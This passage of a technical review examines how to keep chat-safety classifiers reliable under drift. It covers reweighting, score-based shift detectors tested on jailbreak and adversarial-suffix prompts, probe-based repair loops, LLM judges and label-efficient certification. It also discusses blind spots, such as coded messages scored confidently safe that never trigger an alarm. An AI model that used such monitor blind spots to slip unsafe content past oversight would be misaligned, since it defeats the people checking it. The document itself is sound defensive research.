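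Weighting also makes results less stable, because a few heavily weighted examples can determine the threshold. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example with short and long messages, 100 calibration messages have an effective sample size of only 31.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar method for label shift, in which the weight depends on the label.

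### Allowing for errors in the weights

Tibshirani and colleagues' guarantee requires the exact density ratios. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) allows for errors in estimating them. The method computes a range for each ratio and uses the worst case, which is the highest value when the prediction set excludes the calibration example's true label and the lowest otherwise.

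They then keep each source example with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight, which produces a sample that resembles the target. In the earlier example, this keeps all 20 long messages and about 5 of the 80 short ones, so 80% of the sample is long, as in the target. They set the threshold using an exact confidence bound on the error rate in this sample.

Park and colleagues tested this on nine image datasets with an error limit of 10%. Ignoring the shift gave an average error of up to 36.3%. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction exceeded the limit on five of the nine datasets, though never by more than 1.6 percentage points. Their method stayed at or below 7.8% on all nine, but it produced larger prediction sets, which on the hardest dataset contained an average of 216 of the 345 possible labels. For a chat classifier with two labels, larger sets mean that more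 messages get both labels and go to reviewers.

The ranges for the weights depend on the assumption that the source and target densities vary smoothly. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that some such assumption is necessary, because prediction sets with this type of guarantee are uninformative when the shift is completely unknown.

An owner may also want to know when reweighting has stopped working. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by combining weighted conformal prediction with the betting idea behind confidence sequences. For each new labelled example, it calculates the weighted share of calibration scores that are at least as high as the new score. If the weights are right and the labelling hasn't changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The monitor simulates bets against this and raises an alarm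 when the initial stake has grown by a factor of c. If both conditions hold, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1/c. The original proof omitted an assumption about how a shift may depend on past data. Prinster and colleagues later added it and said that their experiments are unaffected.

A second monitor uses only the inputs and starts the reweighting when they change. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to correct. If only the label-based monitor does, the labelling has probably changed. On medical-spending data, Prinster and colleagues detected a change in labelling after an average of 116 examples, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. But the label-based monitor needs the true label of every new example, so it can't check a chat classifier on unlabelled traffic.

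### Detecting a shift from scores alone

Leong used four chat-safety classifiers to test both steps, detecting a shift without labels and then resetting the threshold by reweighting. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion, and ShieldGemma has 9 billion.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts from one of five shifted sets:

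- Paraphrases of harmful prompts
- Harmful prompts in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore
- Harmful passages placed inside long conversations
- Jailbreak prompts from public collections
- Harmful prompts with a suffix optimised to fool a classifier

The detector compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 95% of the early scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.35. To set the alarm level, Leong ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest value of the statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values. This level is imprecise because it depends almost entirely on the two largest values.

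Leong ran 800 tests, covering every combination of classifier, shift and window size with 20 random seeds. The detector succeeded in 694 of them (86.8%), meaning it raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream with no shift. It eventually raised an alarm on all 800 shifted streams, so the 106 failures were all false alarms, either before the shift or on the unshifted stream. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Averaged over both window sizes, delays ranged from 24 prompts for DeBERTa on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish.

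However, these results don't show that the detector can tell when a classifier has become less accurate. The prompts before the shift were all harmless, and most of those after it were harmful. A perfect classifier would give much higher scores after the shift and trigger the alarm, but one that gave harmful prompts the same scores as harmless ones would miss all the harmful prompts without triggering it. Leong acknowledges that the tests measure a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

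Harmless text can trigger the alarm too. Leong cut every prompt to its first 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long conversations. The detector still raised the alarm on the truncated prompts, with average delays of 25 to 47 prompts.

### Why the weights collapsed

Leong then tried to restore 90% coverage with weighted conformal prediction, using 300 calibration prompts. The table shows coverage before the shift and on two of the shifted sets, with and without weights:

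| Classifier | Before shift | Jailbreaks, no weights | Jailbreaks, weighted | Paraphrases, no weights | Paraphrases, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 82.5% | 98.5% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 79.0% | 81.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69.0% | 76.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

The weights helped DeBERTa but did little for the other three. Leong estimated the weights by training a linear classifier to separate source prompts from target prompts using each safety classifier's 768 to 4,096 internal features. With only a few hundred prompts, such a classifier can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if they come from the same distribution. It then gives every calibration prompt almost no chance of belonging to the target, so every estimated density ratio is close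 to 0. Leong had limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10, so they all became 0.1, which has almost the same effect as using no weights.

The usual warning sign, a low effective sample size, doesn't appear here. With 300 weights of 0.1, the effective sample size is 30² / 3, or 300, the highest possible value, so an owner who checked only that number would see no problem with the weighting. The small gains in the table are at least partly an artefact, because Leong gave each new prompt a fixed weight of 1, compared with a total of 30 for the calibration prompts. This raised the threshold slightly.

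To check whether the shift caused the collapse, Leong randomly split unshifted prompts into a false source and a false target. For Text-Moderation, the linear classifier reached 94% accuracy on its training prompts but did little better than guessing on new ones, and 30% of the weights fell to the minimum. Having too many features for too few prompts can therefore cause part of the collapse without any shift. This explanation is incomplete, though, because DeBERTa has the same number of features and its weights didn't collapse in the same test. Leong didn't run the test on the two larger classifiers.

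Leong reduced the features to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. This made the groups harder to separate. On the jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But ShieldGemma's starting figure matches its coverage without weights, and its collapsed weights had already reached 76.5%, so the reduction itself may have added only about 13 percentage points. The result also depends heavily on the number of dimensions, because ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 and both classifiers' weights did at 128. Leong didn't measure coverage with reduced features on the other shifts.

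*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, warns against concluding that the labelling has changed just because reweighting fails with one estimated set of weights. In Leong's tests, the weight estimation itself had failed.

This method has a more basic problem here because all 300 calibration prompts were harmless, while all the shifted prompts in the coverage test were labeled harmful. No weighting of harmless prompts can show how harmful ones will score. Label-shift weights wouldn't help either, because there were no harmful calibration prompts to weight.

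Coverage can still rise, because a higher threshold puts more labels in each set. Suppose a classifier gives a harmful prompt an unsafe probability of 0.2, so the label "unsafe" scores 0.8. With the threshold q at 0.3, the set contains only "safe" and the classifier misses the prompt. With q at 0.85, the set contains both labels, so the prompt counts as covered. If q reaches 1, every set contains both labels and coverage is 100%, but reviewers have to read every message. Leong didn't measure how many sets contained both labels, so the recovered coverage may have come largely from sending more prompts to review.

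### False alarms on mixed traffic

Leong set the shift detector's alarm level using harmless prompts from a single dataset. Real traffic is more varied, so Leong also tested the detector on a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations. With DeBERTa, the detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The detector responds to any difference in scores, and each type of harmless prompt has its own typical scores.

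Creative writing was the main cause. DeBERTa gave 62% of the creative-writing prompts an unsafe probability above 0.5, and Leong removed those before the test. The remaining creative prompts still had scores unusual enough to trigger alarms. The removal also made the mixed traffic easier than a live system's would be, unless the owner could filter out such prompts some other way.

Resetting the alarm level on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the false-alarm rate to 2.6%. An owner can do the same with recent traffic, but it has to be from before the shift. If the sample already contains a new kind of unsafe message, the reset counts those messages as normal and makes the detector less likely to flag them.

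## A repair loop that audits a chat-safety classifier with labels

Reweighting old data can't help when the new messages include something the old labels never covered. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, accept that the owner of a chat-safety classifier will sometimes need new labels, and try to limit how many. Their system checks unlabelled traffic for signs of drift, and the owner collects labels only after an alarm.

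The classifier labels each user prompt and AI assistant reply, taken as a pair, as safe or unsafe, and the application blocks those labeled unsafe. A verdict is wrong if it conflicts with the owner's written policy. A person or a language model labels examples according to the policy, and these labels serve as the reference. "Adherence" is the share of the system's verdicts that match the reference labels. The owner commits to a minimum adherence and tries to stay above it as traffic changes.

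### Predicting when a verdict is wrong

The classifiers are fine-tuned language models, so their activations contain more information about a conversation than the verdict uses. A classifier that learned to flag only harmful content may still represent whether the assistant agreed to help. Sandoval and Topcu train a probe on the classifier's last-layer activations to predict whether its verdict matches the reference label, then calibrate the prediction. The system reverses the verdict if its estimated chance of being right is below 0.5, and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged.

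"Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts have separate probes because a "safe" verdict is wrong when it misses a violation, while an "unsafe" verdict is wrong when it blocks something harmless. Signs of a bomb-making request therefore make a "safe" verdict less likely to be right and an "unsafe" verdict more likely to be right. A single linear probe couldn't capture both effects, because it would give those signs the same weight for either verdict.

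Sharing one calibration can also cause errors. Suppose a probe gives the same score to 900 "safe" verdicts, of which 95% are right, and 100 "unsafe" verdicts, of which 60% are right. A shared calibration would give all of them a 91.5% chance of being right, which is far too high for the "unsafe" ones. In the experiments, though, calibrating the two probes separately changed adherence by less than 0.03 percentage points, while using two probes instead of one raised it by 0.8 to 5.3 points.

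### Missed items caught and safe items blocked

Sandoval and Topcu tested three classifiers on two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF (16,422 pairs) and WildGuardMix (11,708 pairs). GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the reference labels by applying a written policy. In the table, "misses caught" is the share of unsafe pairs passed by the classifier that the system then reversed to "unsafe":

| Dataset and classifier | Adherence, before → after | Misses caught | Safe pairs blocked, before → after |
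| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

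Adherence rose in all six cases, but the best result, for Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, also had the largest increase in false alarms. Roughly half of the pairs in that dataset are unsafe, so catching misses matters more there than it would in ordinary traffic. Suppose only 1,000 of 100,000 pairs were unsafe and the rates in the table stayed the same. Even if Beaver had missed all 1,000, the corrections would catch about 810 of them while wrongly blocking about 6,900 more safe pairs. An owner whose traffic contains few violations would have to recalibrate the probes on a realistic mixture of safe and unsafe pairs before using them.

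The system also takes many labels to set up. Each test used 80% of the labelled pairs to train and calibrate the probes, or about 13,000 pairs for PKU-SafeRLHF. The owner needs access to the classifier's activations too. When the probe received only the classifier's final score, the share of Llama Guard 3's misses that were caught on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 70% to 22%.

Two of the classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Beaver, had never learned one of the policy's rules, which treats an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation even if the reply contains nothing harmful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their recall was about 12 points lower for this rule than for the rules they were trained on. The corrections reduced the gap to within 1.8 points. Recall on the new rule also rose on WildGuardMix, but a gap remained. WildGuard's training already covered the rule, and its recall on PKU-SafeRLHF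 stayed at about 91%.

An owner who bans betting tips could use the same approach by labelling examples under the new policy. However, the evidence is limited to one added rule, and the method can only work if the classifier's activations already contain the relevant information.

### From alarm to audit

The system detects drift by tracking how often the estimated chance that a verdict is correct falls below 0.5 and how often it falls below 0.95, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. A cumulative-sum test on each of these four rates adds up evidence that the rate has risen.

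For example, suppose 10% of "safe" verdicts normally fall below 0.95, and the owner wants to detect a rise to 15%. Each verdict below 0.95 adds ln(0.15/0.10), or 0.405, to a running total. Every other verdict subtracts ln(0.90/0.85), or 0.057, but the total never goes below 0. At the normal rate, the total tends to fall by 0.011 per verdict, so it stays near 0. If the rate rises to 20%, the total gains 0.035 per verdict on average and reaches an alarm level of 5 after about 140 verdicts.

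Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm on WildGuardMix conversations with Llama Guard 3 as the classifier. They trained the probes without ten harm categories, such as fraud and disinformation. Each run started with 2,000 ordinary pairs. Over the next 19,000 pairs, the share from one held-out category rose steadily from 0 to 30%. They call these categories "attacks", although nobody was trying to evade the classifier.

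The alarm went off in all 100 runs, ten for each category. At that point, the attack made up a median of 11.5% of traffic, and about 7,300 pairs had arrived since it began, including about 420 from the new category. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs without drift. All 90 reused the same underlying stream, so the true false-alarm rate is uncertain.

A simpler alarm, which compares recent classifier scores with earlier ones as Leong's detector did, worked almost as well. It caught all 100 attacks at a median share of 13.4% and raised no false alarms in the 90 runs without drift. An owner could use this alarm to decide when to audit, so the probes' main advantage is in correcting verdicts and repairing the system.

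After an alarm, the repair has five steps:

1. Label 300 new pairs from traffic with the same mixture as when the alarm went off.
2. Refit and recalibrate the probes using these labels.
3. Test the new probes on a separate set of 300 labelled pairs.
4. Accept them if recall is at most 5 points below its level before the drift and over-blocking (the share of safe pairs blocked) is at most 5 points above its earlier level.
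5. Otherwise, add 300 labels and try again. After four failed attempts, fine-tune the classifier itself.

### How much the repairs repaired

Sandoval and Topcu ran the loop on 100 drift episodes, again ten for each category. The new probes passed the acceptance test in 79 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt. The loop used a median of 600 labels and a maximum of 1,500. When the only limit was the amount of data available, 87 episodes passed. In the 13 that never passed, increasing the number of labels from 300 to as many as 3,720 changed recall by a median of 0.0 points.

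A repair can pass the test without improving recall. Among the 79 accepted updates, recall rose in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. In the 35 episodes where recall didn't rise, the old probes would have met the recall limit without any repair, because their recall on the same test items was at least as high. The median improvement over all 79 was 1.4 points. The result is better evidence that the system usually stays within its limits during drift than that refitting the probes keeps it there.

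The test is also noisy, because few of its 300 pairs are unsafe. In one episode, 47 pairs were unsafe and the minimum recall was 76%, so the system had to catch at least 36 of them to pass. With a true recall of 70%, it would still pass about one time in five. With a true recall of 81%, the level before the drift, it would fail about one time in six. Certifying a minimum recall with any confidence takes more unsafe examples.

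Each repair is allowed to lose up to 5 points of recall, and the recall measured at one accepted repair becomes the standard for the next. Recall could therefore fall from 81% to 61% over four repairs without failing a test. Keeping the original standard would prevent this.

### The one fine-tuning test

After 13 audits had failed in a disinformation episode, Sandoval and Topcu turned to the last resort and fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 480 of the labels already collected, once for each of five random seeds. Its recall rose from 76.3% to an average of 82.5%, but the share of safe pairs it blocked also rose, from 4.7% to 7.5%. On a larger test set of 2,820 pairs, four of the five fine-tuned models exceeded the over-blocking limit. After new probes corrected their verdicts, all five passed, with a recall of about 79% and 3.3% of safe pairs blocked.

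However, the original classifier also passed on the larger set, both with refitted probes (78.4% recall) and, narrowly, without any probes. The failures that led to fine-tuning may therefore have come from the small test set, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary. Labelling a larger test set before changing the classifier's weights would help an owner avoid unnecessary fine-tuning.

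### Drift that raises no alarm

Like the label-free alarm for adapting models, this alarm can miss confident errors. Suppose 5% of "safe" verdicts normally have estimates below 0.95, and coded messages that look like small talk then grow to a tenth of all "safe" verdicts. If the probes give every coded message an estimate above 0.95, the share below 0.95 drops to 4.5%, and the running total moves away from an alarm. The owner never starts an audit, even though the classifier misses all of these messages.

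A monitor of overall traffic can also miss a change in one type of harm. *DriftGuard* (2026), which describes another system for updating a moderation model, reports that signals of identity-based harm in a set of online comments changed over time, but the general drift alarm didn't go off.

Repeated repairs can make the alarm less sensitive. After each accepted repair, Sandoval and Topcu add the new category to the "normal" traffic and recalibrate the alarm. They tested five sequences of attacks on the same system. Three ended with a failed repair, and two ended with an attack that raised no alarm (fraud in one, material harm in the other). Both categories had always triggered the alarm when they came first. In one of these sequences, attacks already made up more than half of the "normal" traffic.

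The simulated attacks were also simpler than real drift. Each one added a single category from the dataset to recorded English conversations and increased that category's share until the alarm went off or the share reached 30%. The tests don't show what would happen if a new kind of abuse settled at 2% of traffic, or if users changed their wording after the classifier blocked them. An owner could cover some of these gaps by labelling a random sample on a schedule, even when no alarm has gone off.

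### A judge in place of the owner

The loop restores agreement with GPT-5 Nano's labels, so it restores the owner's intent only as far as that model applies the policy correctly. Researchers call a language model in this role a judge. Sandoval and Topcu compared the judge with the datasets' own labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

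Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each assigned the same number of "unsafe" labels at random. On PKU-SafeRLHF, observed agreement was 91.9% and chance agreement was about 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.838. On WildGuardMix, observed agreement was higher, at 93.0%, but kappa was only 0.766 because most pairs there are safe, which raised chance agreement to about 70%.

These are high values for this kind of task. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where people and a language model labelled harmful behaviour in AI replies, kappa was 0.76 between pairs of people and 0.71 between people and the model.

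Many of the labels that Sandoval and Topcu call human came at least partly from other models. About 10,000 of the 11,708 WildGuardMix pairs are from its training set, and *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 labeled most of the replies in that set. The kappa of 0.766 therefore largely measures how well two OpenAI models agree. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 82% of a 500-item sample when judging whether replies were harmful. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a joint labeling process with AI and more than 28 human annotators.

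Those 10,000 pairs also exclude the ten attack categories, so the kappa is weak evidence of how well the judge labels the attacks that the loop has to repair. Judges can do much worse on unfamiliar material. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of replies raised a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that older safety judges did little better than chance on replies to adversarial prompts, though its sample contained only replies that another judge had already flagged.

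The corrections can also move a classifier away from the datasets' labels. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the verdicts against those labels instead of the judge's, agreement rose in four of the six cases and fell in two. It fell most for WildGuard on WildGuardMix, from 98.7% to 95.7%. WildGuard had trained on many of these pairs, so it already matched their labels better than the judge did. If the owner wanted the classifier to match those labels, the corrections more than tripled its error rate. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because the judge's policy can differ from the rules behind the original labels.

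### When the judge changes

The judge in these experiments was a version of GPT-5 Nano that OpenAI plans to shut down on 11 December 2026, with GPT-6 Luna as the recommended replacement. Sandoval and Topcu stored their labels, so other researchers can still repeat the experiments, but anyone running the loop on new traffic after the shutdown would need another judge.

Changing the judge can change the result of the acceptance test even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose the old judge labels 60 test pairs unsafe and the system catches 45 of them, a recall of 75%, which is just too low to pass. If a more lenient judge labels the 15 missed pairs safe, recall rises to 100% and the system passes. The refitted probes would also learn the new judge's standard. The drift alarm wouldn't detect the change in labeling because it doesn't use the judge's labels.

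In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled examples, called anchors, and having the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The anchors and their labels stay the same, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. Li tests for such a change with the betting method described earlier.

Li tested this on judges that rate the quality of AI replies and summaries. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five new items, the test detected a real change of model version in all 60 runs on replies and 50 of 60 on summaries. On replies, the median detection delay was 498 items, or about 100 re-scored anchors. With only 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The method is also weaker when the judge changes on only one topic. If the policy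 changes, the owner has to relabel the anchors.

Anchors can't reveal a problem when the judge stays the same but the traffic changes. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with the intended human policy as new kinds of conversation arrive. A judge might label every old anchor correctly and still misunderstand new slang. To find such errors, people have to label some of the new traffic. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that does this for a judge of recommendation texts. Each week, people rate about 300 texts, with extra weight on newer items. The team revises the judge's instructions if the judge's agreement with the raters falls outside the range of agreement among the raters.

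## Certifying an adapted model from a small labelled sample

The audit loop tested its updates on small samples, one of which had only 47 unsafe pairs. Even catching all 47 would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate was below about 6%. Certifying a lower miss rate requires more unsafe cases, and finding them takes a lot of labelling when they are rare.

### How many unsafe cases it takes

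Suppose the owner wants 95% confidence that an updated monitor's miss rate is below 1%. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the chance that the monitor catches all of n randomly chosen unsafe cases is at most 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5% once n is greater than ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), or about 298.1. The monitor therefore needs to catch all of 299 randomly chosen unsafe cases.

A monitor's true miss rate has to be well below the limit for it to pass this test reliably. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, it would catch all 299 unsafe cases only 22% of the time, and with a rate of 0.1%, it would still fail about a quarter of the time. The owner can decide in advance to allow one miss, which requires 473 unsafe cases, or two, which requires 628.

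If one case in a thousand is unsafe, finding 299 of them by random sampling means labelling about 299,000 cases. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, assume that an engineer can label an example every two seconds. At that speed, one person would need about 21 eight-hour days, but most conversations take longer than two seconds to read. Writing 299 unsafe test cases would take far less work, but it would certify the monitor only for cases like those.

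### Sampling by score

The monitor's own scores can show where unsafe cases are likely to be. Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, recommend this for social media platforms, because estimating recall from a plain random sample can be extremely expensive. In the invented example below, a million messages contain 1,000 unsafe ones, and the owner labels 1,000 messages from each of three score groups:

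| Score group | Messages | Unsafe messages | Unsafe messages expected in 1,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 10,000 | 900 | 90 |
| Suspicious, but no alarm | 40,000 | 80 | 2 |
| Clearly safe | 950,000 | 20 | 0.02 |

The 3,000 labels include about 92 unsafe messages, compared with 3 in a random sample of the same size. Each unsafe message in the alarm group counts as 10, and each one in the suspicious group counts as 40, to correct for the uneven sampling. A typical sample contains no unsafe messages from the clearly safe group, so the estimated miss rate is 80/980, or 8.2%, compared with a true rate of 10%.

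Skipping the clearly safe group can hide a large rise in the miss rate, even though labelling that group usually finds no unsafe messages. If 1,000 unsafe messages in new slang arrive and the monitor scores them all as clearly safe, the true miss rate rises to 55%, but an owner who never samples that group still estimates it at 8.2%.

Even 1,000 labels from the clearly safe group give only a weak guarantee. If none of them is unsafe, the group could still contain about 2,800 unsafe messages at 95% confidence, which would put the miss rate at 76%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the owner would have to show that fewer than one in 95,000 of the clearly safe messages is unsafe. That takes about 285,000 labels from this group alone, almost as many as random sampling. Sampling by score greatly reduces the number of labels needed to estimate the miss rate when the scores are informative,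 but it saves very few if the owner wants a guarantee against confident misses.

A second model could pick out suspicious messages within the clearly safe group. The same limit then applies to messages that both models score as safe.

Pinterest samples by score every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. It draws each item with a probability proportional to

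views × (s^γ + ε)

where s is the item's risk score, γ controls how strongly the sampling favours high scores, and ε is a small constant that gives every item some chance of selection. Compared with sampling by views alone, the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, which would otherwise take about 3.4 times as many labels. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. With γ = 4, an item that scores 0.1 is about 10,000 times less likely to be sampled than one that scores 1. If it is sampled and breaks the policy, it counts about 10,000 times as much, so a single item can dominate the estimate.

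Sampling by score can also select the wrong cases to label. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) estimated classifiers' overall error rates. On a breast-cancer dataset with 50 labels, sampling by score did slightly worse than random sampling. Dividing the cases into groups and then sampling by score within each group was about as accurate as random sampling with 1.65 times as many labels. This combined method was usually best, but sampling by score alone did better in some tests, including one on handwritten digits.

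### From an alarm to an action

An owner also has to decide how to act on the result. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, Drift2Act, that chooses whether to adapt a model, hand its cases to a human, restore an earlier version or retrain.

Drift2Act first estimates the probabilities of no drift, covariate shift, concept shift, and a shift in one subgroup. To do this, it compares the latest 256 inputs with 2,048 reference inputs, using changes in the model's internal features, its average uncertainty and the most affected subgroup. It also tracks calibration error when labels arrive.

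The probabilities follow Bayes' rule. Suppose Drift2Act starts with 70% on no drift and 10% on each of the three other possibilities, and the new signals are ten times as likely under covariate shift as under any other possibility. The probability of covariate shift then rises from 10% to 1/1.9, or about 53%.

Lamaakal and colleagues trained this step on artificial drift. For two of their three main datasets, they simulated concept shift by changing the labels and leaving the inputs unchanged. Only the calibration signal, which uses labels, can reveal such a change.

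The next step is an upper bound on the current error rate. Drift2Act picks random cases from a window of 1,024 recent inputs, and their labels arrive 50 steps later. The bound is the error rate among n labelled cases plus a margin:

√( ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n )

δ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong at that step. The values of δ sum to 5% over all steps, so the bound holds throughout the stream with at least 95% probability, like a confidence sequence.

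If the bound is at most 20%, Drift2Act chooses among doing nothing, recalibrating, adapting by entropy minimisation and obtaining more labels. It weighs the cost of each action against its expected benefit under the likely types of drift. In the simulations used to set these benefits, adaptation lowered the error rate by 7 percentage points under covariate shift but by only 3 under concept shift. If the bound is above 20%, Drift2Act hands cases to a fallback such as human review and schedules a rollback to an earlier, validated model. If the last rollback was too recent, it retrains the model instead.

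Lamaakal and colleagues tested Drift2Act on tissue slides from different hospitals (Camelyon17), pictures in different styles (DomainNet) and a synthetic stream of small photographs. A violation is a step on which the error rate is above 20%, excluding cases that the system hands over:

| Stream | Method | Violations | Steps to recover | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camelyon17 | Alarm only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
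| Camelyon17 | Always adapt | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Drift2Act without the bound | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Camelyon17 | Drift2Act | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |
| DomainNet | Alarm only | 63 | 260 | 4.1 |
| DomainNet | Always adapt | 6 | 110 | 64.0 |
| DomainNet | Drift2Act without the bound | 11 | 141 | 22.5 |
| DomainNet | Drift2Act | 1 | 88 | 29.8 |
| Synthetic | Alarm only | 52 | 185 | 2.6 |
| Synthetic | Always adapt | 4 | 66 | 52.0 |
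| Synthetic | Drift2Act without the bound | 8 | 84 | 16.8 |
| Synthetic | Drift2Act | 0 | 58 | 21.2 |

The reported violations and recovery times are inconsistent, which casts doubt on the apparent finding that Drift2Act was safer than constant adaptation at less than half the cost. Lamaakal and colleagues define recovery time as the number of steps from the start of the drift until the error rate is at or below 20%. A stream with no violations should therefore have a recovery time of zero, not 62 or 58.

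The costs are also hard to explain. Each label costs 0.05 units, an adaptation costs 1 and a retraining costs 12. The labelling budget was 3,000 labels, which would cost 150 units. Drift2Act's total cost on Camelyon17 was 24.6, enough for at most 492 labels even if it did nothing else. The researchers don't report how many labels it bought. Alarm-only monitoring cost 3.2 on the same stream, although it takes no action.

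The margin is a bigger problem because Drift2Act requests at most 64 labels at a time, which gives a margin of 0.31 at the first step and a larger one later. The bound would be above 20% even if the model made no errors, so Drift2Act would always hand over. The reported results must depend on pooling labels from many requests, a tighter bound or some other unstated change. Tighter bounds exist, since a single test of 64 labels with no errors would show an error rate below 4.6%.

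The general design is still sensible, because it uses unlabelled signals to propose an action but requires labels from a random sample to show that the model is safe. For a safety monitor, though, the bound would have to cover the miss rate, because a monitor that never raises an alarm can have a very low overall error rate.

### Correcting an automatic judge

A language model can label far more cases than people can, but its mistakes bias estimates based on its labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses a small set of true labels to measure and remove that bias.

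Suppose an automatic judge checks 20,000 of a monitor's verdicts and finds errors in 2.0% of them. People then label a random 500 cases from the same traffic. Among these 500, the judge misses 8 real errors and flags 2 correct verdicts as errors. It therefore understates the error rate by 6/500, or 1.2 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 3.2%.

Most of the interval's width comes from the 500 labelled cases. The judge is wrong on 10 of them, so the variance of its error is about 10/500 − 0.012², or 0.0199. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.63 percentage points. Sampling error in the 20,000 judged cases raises this to 0.64. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 1.9% to 4.5%. The interval is approximate because it depends on only ten mistakes.

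The 500 labels alone would give an interval of about 1.7% to 4.7%, so the judge's 20,000 judgments narrow it only about as much as 260 extra labels would.

The method makes no assumption about the judge's quality, but a bad judge makes the interval wider. If the judge missed all 16 real errors among the 500 and reported 50 false ones, the interval would be about twice as wide as with labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the judge's results by a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses the labels alone.

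When unsafe cases are rare, the labelled sample should favour high-risk cases and correct for the uneven sampling, as above. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items break a policy and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its detections are false. A random sample of 500 items would contain, on average, only 0.5 false detections and 0.5 unsafe cases, too few to measure the judge's false-alarm rate or miss rate accurately.

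### Watching for harm with a few labels per step

Zhang and colleagues applied this correction to Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shifts. At each step, they used one true label and a judge's labels for 15 other cases. They chose the weight of the judge's labels using only data from earlier steps, so the limit on false alarms holds however bad the judge is.

The judge saved only a little time. In the image test described earlier, the alarm went off at about step 760 with the judge and about step 800 with labels alone.

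In another test, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200, and its error rate passed the limit at step 280. With labels alone, the alarm went off at about step 530. Adding a judge brought this down to step 509 with the weakest of five judges and step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest. The best judge cut the delay after step 280 by about a third. One reason for the limited gain is that when the judge's scores are given full weight, the corrected estimate can range from −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, which makes the confidence bound looser.

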